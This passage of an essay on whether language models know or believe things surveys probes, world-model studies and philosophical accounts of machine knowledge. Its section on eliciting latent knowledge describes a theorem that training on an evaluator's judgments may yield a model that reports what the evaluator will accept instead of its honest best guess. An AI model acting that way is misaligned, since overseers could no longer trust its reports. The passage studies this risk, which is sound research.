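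The first definition seems too strict. Many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs even though they know that platypuses are mammals that do. They mean that mammals in general don't, so they aren't contradicting themselves, and the same may be true of the model. Requiring belief in everything that follows also brings back the problem of logical omniscience. In practice, a tester can only check a sample of consequences.

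The second test has a different weakness, which is that a model can give a correct justification on request even if that justification had nothing to do with why it gave its first answer. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing the answer to its source in the training data instead. For the fourth definition, they propose checking whether a model can tell reliable training data from unreliable data, which is closer to what reliabilists would ask for. They admit that how to test for intellectual virtue is an open question.

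In the same survey, only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. Among philosophers, 11% said language models know things now and 54% said they don't, compared with 34% and 31% of computer scientists. More people thought language models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Some 33% of philosophers said knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans and 30% said it shouldn't, compared with 44% and 34% of computer scientists. These are the opinions of a small group in 2024 and may have changed since.

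*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) defends a less demanding kind of knowledge, which the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge. Davies set three conditions for it. Roughly, we must be able to describe the system's inputs and outputs by their meaning (semantic description), its internal states must have a structure that corresponds to this description (syntactic structure), and a common internal cause must explain cases that share a meaning (causal systematicity). A model might meet the last condition if the same internal state contributes to every answer that depends on what the capital of France is. Davies denied that neural networks could meet these conditions, but Budding argues that certain features of language models do. Truth is not among the conditions, however, so a model that was systematically wrong about the capital of France could apparently meet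 them too. Tacit knowledge in this sense therefore seems closer to belief.

In *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues used 13,000 questions to test whether 24 models understand the difference between belief and knowledge in other people. In one task, a user says that they believe something and then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better when the question attributed the false belief to someone else, with the newer models answering correctly 95% of the time.

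The models therefore had some grasp of false belief, like the older children who know that Sally will look in the basket. The failures probably occurred because developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, and the models did this instead of answering the question. That would still be a fault in a system that has to record what a patient believes. But it doesn't show that the models lacked beliefs of their own, and newer models may not make the same mistake.

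### Reading beliefs from the inside

If a model's answers can mislead us, we might hope to read its beliefs from its internal states. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria in 2024, which Millière and Buckner summarize. An internal state should count as representing a belief only if it meets all of them:

1. Accuracy: it tracks the truth.
2. Coherence: it is logically consistent across related claims.
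3. Uniformity: the same method of decoding it works for different subjects.
4. Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

The first criterion applies to a model's beliefs as a whole, since a single belief can be false. The criteria matter because researchers can easily train a probe that seems to detect truth. They record the model's internal state for many true and false statements and fit a formula that separates the two groups. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that some popular probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had been trained on. Suppose a probe has learned to detect familiar combinations of words instead of truth. It will correctly label "Paris is in France" as true, but will also label "Paris is not in France" as true. This probe meets the first criterion on its original statements but fails the second.

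This was evidence against particular probes rather than against the existence of beliefs, since a model could have beliefs that a bad probe misses. Other researchers have doubted that models have stable beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein accept that language models have robust internal representations, but note that models often give different answers when someone rewords a question, which is a reason to doubt that the representations are full beliefs.

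Some of the clearest positive results come from applying the use criterion. Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Using probes, they could read the position of the pieces from its internal states. When they changed the internal state for one square, the network chose moves that would have been legal on the altered board. This is good evidence of a world model in a minimal sense, because the network contains a map of the board and depends on it. Later work found that the network seems to work out the position with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method. There is no evidence that it uses its map to plan ahead.

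The flight model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations also does fairly well by these criteria. The beliefs a probe finds in it are reasonably accurate and don't depend on the order of the evidence, and the model partly relies on them. But the experiments covered only one task, so they can't show uniformity.

A state that meets all four criteria still needs something to make it about the world, such as the functions that teleosemantic theories rely on. Millière and Buckner suggest that training a model to predict the next word may give its states only the function of tracking text. They also describe an argument by Dimitri Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can give states the function of tracking the world, because it favors states that lead to factually accurate answers.

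Once we settle what a state is supposed to track, we can test whether an error was a misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe shows that its internal state represents the subject as plural. If changing that state to "singular" makes the model write the correct verb, we can reasonably say that a false representation caused the mistake. The frost alarm is too simple for this test because its only state is also its output.

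### Why rewarding correct answers can't guarantee honesty

Another approach is to train a model to tell us what it believes. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of how to do this "eliciting latent knowledge". "Latent" refers to facts that the people asking the questions can't observe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that one natural solution can't be guaranteed to work. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it is the model's own best guess, so that an answer y to a question about Y is honest when

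P(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = z | what the model observes) for every alternative z,

where the probabilities come from the model's own picture of the world. A football referee who trusts good linesmen can be honest and still make a wrong call, because the linesmen occasionally make mistakes.

If a model is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses are always true, so being honest is the same as being truthful. We could try to make such a model honest by rewarding true answers, but someone has to judge which answers are true. Suppose a greenhouse model reads dozens of instruments and reports whether there is frost, and the grower rewards it after checking one outdoor thermometer. While the thermometer works, the model earns the same reward whether it reports the frost or reports what the grower will conclude from the thermometer. If the thermometer breaks, a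 model that learned the first policy still answers honestly, while one that learned the second gives answers that the grower will accept.

The theorem generalizes this. Even if the evaluator never makes a mistake during training, the training method may produce a model that predicts the evaluator's judgments instead of an honest one. This can happen if the evaluator would make a mistake in some other situation and the method has no preference between models that do equally well in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the model can learn to predict them, then every model that does as well as possible will predict the evaluator's judgments instead of being honest, because honesty would reduce its reward.

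The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions:

- The model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. A real model might have concepts that match none of ours.
- The model is never wrong about what it directly observes, though it can be wrong about everything else.
- Questions ask for the value of a variable, and the model answers with a single best guess. After one alarm, "there is frost" would be an honest answer even though the model's credence was only 0.679.
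- The training method doesn't favor honest models over other models that do equally well.

Dropping the first two assumptions would probably make the problem harder. The last one is more important, because it limits what the theorem rules out. The theorem shows only that training may produce a dishonest model, not how likely this is. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, and an honest model might be simpler than one that also has to predict its evaluator. Nobody has shown that it would be, so developers can't rely on this.

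The same history of rewards fits both a model that reports frost and a model that reports what the grower will believe about frost, so we can't tell from that history which one we have. This closely parallels the disjunction problem.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal states as well as its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest researching them. But a truth probe can have the same problem. Researchers fit it to statements that people have labeled as true or false, so it may learn to detect what people would call true. It would then fail on the questions that people can't answer.

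## Whether human knowledge should be the model for machine knowledge

Most of the tests that researchers apply to language models are based on human knowledge. They require beliefs, consistency, or reasons that a person would accept, and a model that lacks these fails. The philosophers whom Fierro and colleagues surveyed were split over whether non-humans need a separate definition of knowledge. One approach is to start from the mental states of people who know things and check which of these a machine shares. Every difference between a machine and a person is then a possible reason to deny that the machine knows anything. Another is to start from a more general notion, of which human knowledge is one kind, and check whether a machine has some other kind. A difference may then show only that the machine knows things differently.

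### Paul's general notion of knowledge

The philosopher L. A. Paul defended the second approach in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. She proposes that knowing something means having information and being able to use it to guide action. Human knowledge fits this description, and so might the knowledge of systems that work quite differently.

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), Paul and the psychologist Ilker Yildirim had already distinguished "worldly" from "instrumental" knowledge. People who know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball have worldly knowledge, because they grasp this fact by using a world model, here a mental model of how objects move and respond to forces. A system has instrumental knowledge when it knows true propositions because of its abilities, such as the ability to answer a wide range of questions. A model that learns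 to predict text could acquire such abilities by working out which task a passage involves. After "TL;DR", for example, it should predict a summary. Translation programs suggest that a system can do a task like this well with little or no knowledge of the things the text is about.

Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it was right every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten, although someone who pictured the objects would give the same answer to both questions. Yildirim and Paul suggested that GPT-4 might be comparing how plausible the two phrases are, given the patterns in its training text, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones.

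They also suggested why a language model might not learn more about the world. A detailed world model takes a lot of computation, and many tasks don't need one. A rough simulation is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, though not to predict its exact path. Training may therefore give a model only as much worldly knowledge as its usual tasks require. On this view, instrumental knowledge can include more or less worldly knowledge.

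In the 2026 article, instrumental knowledge consists in reliably and successfully using an instrument for a well-defined task. Paul's example is a chatbot that says where the Koraku-en garden is. If it names the right Japanese city, we can restate the three conditions of the traditional analysis for it:

1. The answer must be true, exactly as it must be for a person.
2. The chatbot must have what Paul calls an instrumental belief. In terms of her general notion, it must have the information about the garden's location and be able to use it for its task, which is to answer the question. It doesn't have to picture the garden or feel sure of anything.
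3. The chatbot must be reliable at tasks of this kind, so that the answer isn't a lucky guess. It doesn't have to be able to defend the answer.

This is close to reliabilism but requires a less demanding kind of belief. Paul's taxonomy of knowers ranges from *C. elegans*, a roundworm with about 300 nerve cells, to language models. It excludes thermostats and the digger wasp *Sphex* because their behavior is too inflexible, and the frost controller would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

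The general notion makes knowledge factive if "information" is used in Dretske's sense. In Scarantino's weaker sense, we would need to add that what the system knows must be true. Piccinini and Hetherington have a similar view of knowledge but make this requirement explicit. For them, knowing that P is knowing how to represent the fact that P, ground the representation in that fact, and use it to guide action when needed. The grower who relies on a jammed sensor has a representation of frost that guides action, but the frost didn't produce it, so their view excludes this case. Paul's definition should exclude it too, but does so only if having information includes being connected to the fact in the right way.

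### The charge of anthropocentrism

Paul considers it anthropocentric to deny that machines have knowledge because they lack human mental states. The charge seems to rest on four premises:

1. To know something is to have information and the capacity to use it to guide action.
2. People do this with particular equipment, such as conscious beliefs and rich models of the world.
3. Some animals and machines do it with different equipment.
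4. If some knowers lack a certain piece of equipment, knowledge doesn't require it.

A machine could therefore know things without any of the human equipment. But anyone who thinks knowledge requires a human kind of belief will reject the first premise, so the charge won't persuade them unless that premise has independent support.

Hilary Kornblith, in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), points out that scientists who study animal cognition regularly say that animals, such as piping plovers and dolphins, know things. Kornblith argues that this is literally true, because the knowledge helps to explain what the animals do. A plover that leads a fox away from its nest needs to be right about where the nest is, and over many such encounters it needs a reliable way of being right. Kornblith concludes that knowledge is reliably produced true belief, and that this is what people have always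 meant by the word.

Kornblith offers a sensible way to start from familiar cases without making people the standard. Chemists studied samples of water to find out what they had in common, and the fact that people drink it turned out to be irrelevant. We can likewise start from people and plovers and look for whatever explains their success. But Kornblith still requires belief, so his view supports reliability as a condition for knowledge more than it supports Paul's weaker notion of belief. Some readers also take him to require that natural selection produced the capacity for knowledge, which would exclude language models unless training can play the same role.

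A review of Kornblith's collection *A Naturalistic Epistemology* objects that if we study knowledge empirically, we will find too many phenomena that the word "knowledge" could refer to. Reliably produced true belief is one candidate, but true belief that guides action also explains a good deal about plovers. *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* takes Kornblith's theory as a promising start but argues that there is more than one kind of knowledge. Other critics say that even unreflective human knowledge involves logical reasoning that animals without language can't do. If they are right, people may have different things in common with plovers than with chatbots, which have language but don't need to protect a nest.

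Vallverdú (2026) goes further than Paul by proposing an "alien epistemology", the study of ways of knowing that depart from the usual human model. It covers language models as well as autism, ADHD and synesthesia. This is a useful reminder that people don't all know things in the same way. But everyone already agrees that autistic people know things, so the variety among people doesn't show that machines do too.

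### Maps, abacuses and traffic lights

Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied to Yildirim and Paul's article with *LLMs don't know anything*. They wrote that "the map does not know the way home" and that an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. They argue that people need knowledge to make and use such tools, but the tools themselves have none. They see language models as tools too, which carry out our tasks, such as directing a tourist to Koraku-en, but have no tasks of their own. The models' answers, in their view, are true and relevant only by our standards.

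Goddu and colleagues are right that a map knows nothing, but it isn't clear that this extends to everything people make for a purpose. A language model's internal states affect what it writes next, whereas a map does nothing with what is printed on it. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model can only predict tokens because developers trained it to do so. Inferring that a system knows nothing because people built it as a tool seems similarly hasty. A guide dog performs tasks for its owner, yet it knows where the curb is. Goddu and colleagues could reply that a dog has needs of its own. That is true, but this makes having needs the test for knowledge, and they would have to explain why something without needs can't know where a garden is.

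Goddu and colleagues' second argument is that no amount of prediction can provide an understanding of what it is to make something happen, which children acquire by acting and by watching others act. Someone who sees lights on a wall repeatedly go green, yellow, red can predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it. Goddu and colleagues add that psychologists already use "instrumental knowledge" for what an animal learns about the effects of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Yildirim and Paul's use of the term therefore leaves out its main feature, learning from one's own actions.

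The complaint about the name is fair. The claim about prediction holds for data like the lights, but ordinary text contains more. A log that records only that the heater and the alarm are always on together doesn't show which affects the other. But suppose the grower's diary also records experiments. When the grower pressed the alarm's test button on a warm evening, the heater came on, but when the grower turned on the heater by hand, the alarm stayed silent. To predict the diary's entry on the next experiment, a model has to keep track of which device controls the other. That is more than guessing the next color, though it may still fall short of understanding what it is to make something happen.

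Language models can also act. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* describes a task in which a model has to reach a goal by handling objects in containers, so its outputs affect what happens in the task. Goddu and colleagues say that language models aren't agents and don't really do anything. Paul also defines knowledge partly by its role in guiding action, so the two sides agree that knowledge and action are connected, but disagree about whether something counts as acting if nothing is at stake for it.

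### Consciousness, understanding and the state of knowing

Some writers think that knowledge requires consciousness. According to *A Concise Account of Information as Meaning Ascribed to Symbols*, people can claim to know something only if they are aware of knowing it. This may be true of claiming knowledge, but people know many things they aren't currently aware of. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. A weaker requirement is that a knower be able to become conscious of what it knows. This would still exclude a machine that can never be conscious, but the requirement needs a defense, because an unconscious state can be just as accurate and guide the same actions.

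Requiring understanding is more plausible, and Brandom's requirement that believers be able to give and use reasons is one version of this. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because it has no contact with the things speakers intend to talk about. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, mentions that language models don't seem to have sensorimotor representations or a cognitive map of space. If so, a chatbot may say which city Koraku-en is in without representing the city as a place one could walk around. But plenty of people know that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia and almost nothing else about it. If we credit them with knowledge, we can't deny it to the chatbot just because its understanding is limited, so the skeptic has to argue that it has no understanding at all.

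In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) connects knowledge with minds for a different reason: he holds that knowing is itself a mental state, one we can't analyze as believing plus other factors. He recalls that when he gave a talk on this in New Mexico in 1994, one philosopher said he would give up philosophy if Williamson was right, while a professor of English seemed to wonder why anyone needed to argue for it. Williamson thinks the professor of English had the natural view, though he admits that this doesn't prove it correct.

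One of his arguments for putting knowledge before belief comes from his work on telling things apart. To discriminate between two rods x and y by length is to come to know that their lengths, l(x) and l(y), differ. The rods are therefore indiscriminable in length if, for all one knows, their lengths are the same. If we write ◊ for "it is possible, given what one knows, that", the following should always hold:

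if l(x) = l(y), then ◊[l(x) = l(y)].

Nobody can discriminate between rods of the same length, though they may think they can. Discriminating between them would require knowing something that rules out their being equal, but we can know only truths, and truths can't conflict with each other. The principle fails if we define discrimination by rational belief instead of knowledge, because someone with misleading evidence may rationally believe that two equal rods differ, and would then count as having told them apart. We could fix this by requiring the beliefs to be true, but Williamson considers that artificial and thinks it simpler to use knowledge from the start.

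A factory machine that sorts rods by length seems to discriminate between them. If discriminating is coming to know, either the machine knows that the rods differ, and so has a mental state, or it doesn't discriminate in the same sense as a person does. Williamson's view alone doesn't settle which, because it doesn't specify what can have a mind. But it does conflict with Paul's method. If Williamson is right, we can't construct knowledge by adding truth and reliability to an instrumental belief, and a system without mental states can't know anything.

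### Explaining what a model does

Another test of whether machines have such states is whether we need to mention them to explain what the machines do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by defending the view that we don't. They base this view on the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. It holds that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or intentions.

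Language models write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that the meaning of these sentences can still come from people. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy refers to Shakespeare because of its connection to the original. A language model's words get their meanings from human text in a similar way, and the model's habit of combining words into intelligible sentences comes from that text too.

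Lederman and Mahowald themselves challenge the library view with invented names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for them, and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so it can't have got its reference from human text. They consider whether the reference could come from the people who trained the model, designed it, wrote the prompt or read the answer, and find difficulties with each. For example, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if chance had produced the prompt and nobody had meant anything by it. It is simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for him.

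The step from there to real intentions depends on interpretationism, the view associated with Dennett and McCarthy that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, though they don't claim to show that it is true. For example, your credence in interpretationism might be 0.3. If interpretationism is true, the invented names raise the probability that models have beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8, and if it is false, the probability stays at 0.2. Your credence that models have beliefs should then rise from 0.29 to 0.38. This reasoning is sound, but the increase is modest and depends on how well rival explanations account for the evidence. Lederman and Mahowald call for more testing of how reliably models can do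 such tasks.

Chalmers thinks that to understand AI systems we will need to attribute something like beliefs and goals to them, whatever we decide about their minds. We have to identify whole propositions and not just the concepts active in a system, because the same concepts occur in "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". We also have to identify the system's attitude to each proposition, since it might believe it, want it to be true, or merely be supposing it. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that would record a system's most important attitudes over time.

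Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, to avoid arguments about minds. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. He thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which is really belief are at least partly verbal. He doubts that the ordinary word "belief" applies only to creatures organized like us, but says that if it does, we can design a new word without that restriction.

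This supports Paul's method, since it shows how a general notion can be useful without presupposing a human mind. It gives weaker support to her conclusion, because Chalmers, unlike Paul, includes the thermostat, and because a generalized attitude can be false or accidentally true. To count as knowledge, such an attitude would also have to be true and meet whatever condition rules out luck.

### Where flexibility begins

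Paul's exclusion of thermostats seems right, but the reason for it needs to be more precise. According to *The Road to Wanting*, a thermostat doesn't predict the consequences of its actions, search for actions that would lead to a preferred result, or learn from what happens. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep running the heater without detecting the fault.

The *Sphex* wasp is a harder case. It digs a burrow, paralyzes a cricket with its sting, drags it to the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If someone meanwhile moves the cricket a short way off, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the well-known version of the story, it repeats this as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. Keijzer (2013) describes how Dean Wooldridge's version became a classic of cognitive science that Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter often repeated. The observations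 go back to the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, who also found some wasps that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions, so at least some of these wasps are more flexible than the story suggests.

Even the wasp in the story is inflexible only about inspecting its burrow. It also has to bring the cricket back from wherever it caught it, which requires different movements every time. The wasp's stupid behavior at the entrance would be an odd reason to deny that it knows where its burrow is, especially if a roundworm with 300 nerve cells can know things. It seems better to apply the test to each piece of information than to the whole animal. The wasp can use the location of its burrow to plan many different routes, whereas the frost controller can use an alarm only to switch on a heater.

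*What is it like to be a bot?* suggests another distinction, between systems that respond only to conditions at their own surface, such as thermostats, and systems whose behavior an observer can make sense of only as organized around lasting, distant things. The wasp passes this test too, because its burrow explains its route better than any stimulus along the way. For the chatbot, the surface conditions are the words it receives, so we should ask whether its answers depend on the garden or on the wording. For example, Okayama has a Koraku-en and Tokyo has a Koishikawa Koraku-en. A chatbot that kept the two apart however a tourist phrased the question, and adjusted its directions to the starting station, would be more flexible than one that could only complete a familiar sentence.

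Neither test provides a sharp boundary. Paul could accept this, as Dennett does for belief, and say that there are borderline knowers. But then we shouldn't expect a definite answer for every organism on her list.

### Whether the description of language models is out of date

Paul credits language models with instrumental rather than worldly knowledge, partly because she assumes they lack world models and are often unreliable. Both assumptions were more reasonable in 2023 than they are now.

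The evidence for world models that Yildirim and Paul reviewed was thin. In one study, the distances between colors inside a language model correlated at only about 0.2 with the distances people perceive, though Yildirim and Paul expected better models to do better. Othello-GPT contained a map of the board, but it needed more than a million training examples for a small game in which every square has its own token. Researchers have since found states inside small transformers that closely match a Bayesian posterior, and more modest evidence in larger models. It is therefore too strong to say that language models have no world models.

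How much this evidence shows depends on what a world model is. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes it as a compressed, causal model of some aspect of the world that a system can run as a simulation. It also notes that programs often succeed without one. For example, a program that learned to play a paddle-and-ball video game seems to have relied on patterns of pixels rather than any concept of a paddle. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* distinguishes between representations that help to predict the world in general and those that keep only what the current goal requires. A model with the second kind would have some worldly knowledge, limited by its tasks, much as Yildirim and Paul predicted.

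The best models of late 2026 are far more reliable than GPT-4 was. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics, though small changes to a task can still make their performance collapse. They add that a model can succeed for the wrong reasons, for instance because the test questions were in its training data. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model will do well on other kinds of questions. Chalmers suggests judging each issue separately. Consistently giving the right answer suggests that a model has a true belief, and consistently giving the same wrong answer suggests a false one. If the answer depends on how the question is phrased, the model probably has no stable belief.

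Language models' greater reliability strengthens Paul's case that they know things, but better evidence that they have world models weakens her reason for assigning them a separate kind of knowledge. Instrumental knowledge requires reliable success, so a model's unreliability was a reason to doubt that it had either instrumental or worldly knowledge, not a reason to attribute only the instrumental kind.

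### Whether instrumental knowledge is still knowledge

A critic might say that Paul has changed the subject. If "knowing" now means having information and being able to use it, few people would deny that a chatbot can do that, but the dispute was about something else.

We sometimes have good reason to extend a word to new cases. A bee's compound eyes are very different from ours, but we say that bees see because their eyes do much the same for them as ours do for us. A camera forms a sharper image than a bee's eye, but we don't say that it sees, because it does nothing with the image. By this standard, instrumental knowledge can fairly be called knowledge. It is true and not a matter of luck, it guides what the system does, and people can rely on it.

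The reference to a well-defined task is a bigger problem. Reliably using an instrument for a task sounds like knowing how to do something, while Yildirim and Paul's definition concerns knowledge of true propositions. Someone who knows where Koraku-en is can use this fact for tasks that nobody specified, such as choosing a hotel or noticing that a friend's photo must be from somewhere else. If a chatbot could use the fact only to answer "Where is Koraku-en?", we might say it knew how to answer the question but not where the garden was. This suggests that the range of tasks a fact can be used for matters more than the distinction between knowing how and knowing that.

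### Choosing the concept by its use

A pluralist would give up the search for one right notion of machine knowledge. *Machine understanding* (2026) takes this approach to understanding, which it treats as a relation between a system and a target. It recommends specifying the system, the target and the relation instead of defending one account of understanding. We could do the same for knowledge. The answer to "Does it know where Koraku-en is?" may differ between a language model alone and the same model with a search engine, and may also vary with the purpose of the question.

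A tourist who asks a chatbot about Japan needs it to be reliable on such questions, whether or not it has beliefs or a map of the country. An engineer who wants to find out what a system has learned needs a broader notion of knowledge. If a vacuum cleaner has a usable model of its owner's psychology, the engineer should count that model as knowledge even if the machine has never acted on it. Someone who wants to explain a system's behavior needs to know which information it used, and false beliefs matter as much as true ones. If a greenhouse chatbot reports frost accurately while a separate program controls the vents, the chatbot is worth trusting about frost, but its knowledge doesn't explain why the vents closed.

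Using separate notions of knowledge is practical, and it fits well with Chalmers's view that several kinds of explanation can be useful at once. Once we have specified the system, the target and the relation, there is still a fact to find out, so some answers are better than others. The drawback is that we would have to establish separately what we usually assume together. When we say that a person knows something, we usually assume that they are right, that they will act on it, and that we can ask them about it. A company might show that its chatbot answers medical questions reliably and say that it "knows medicine", and a patient might then infer, without evidence, that it would notice if their own case was unusual.

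Pluralism also explains away some disagreements too easily. Goddu and colleagues could accept that chatbots are reliable, usable sources of information and still think Paul was wrong to say that chatbots know things. If the two sides mean different things by "know", neither is mistaken, but both seem to think they disagree about more than a word. Goddu and colleagues think that a knower must be an agent with purposes of its own, and that our concept of knowledge is valuable partly because it distinguishes such agents from other things. A pluralist can accept their notion of knowledge as one among several, but can't say whether it should be the main one without doing the kind of philosophy that pluralism was supposed to avoid.
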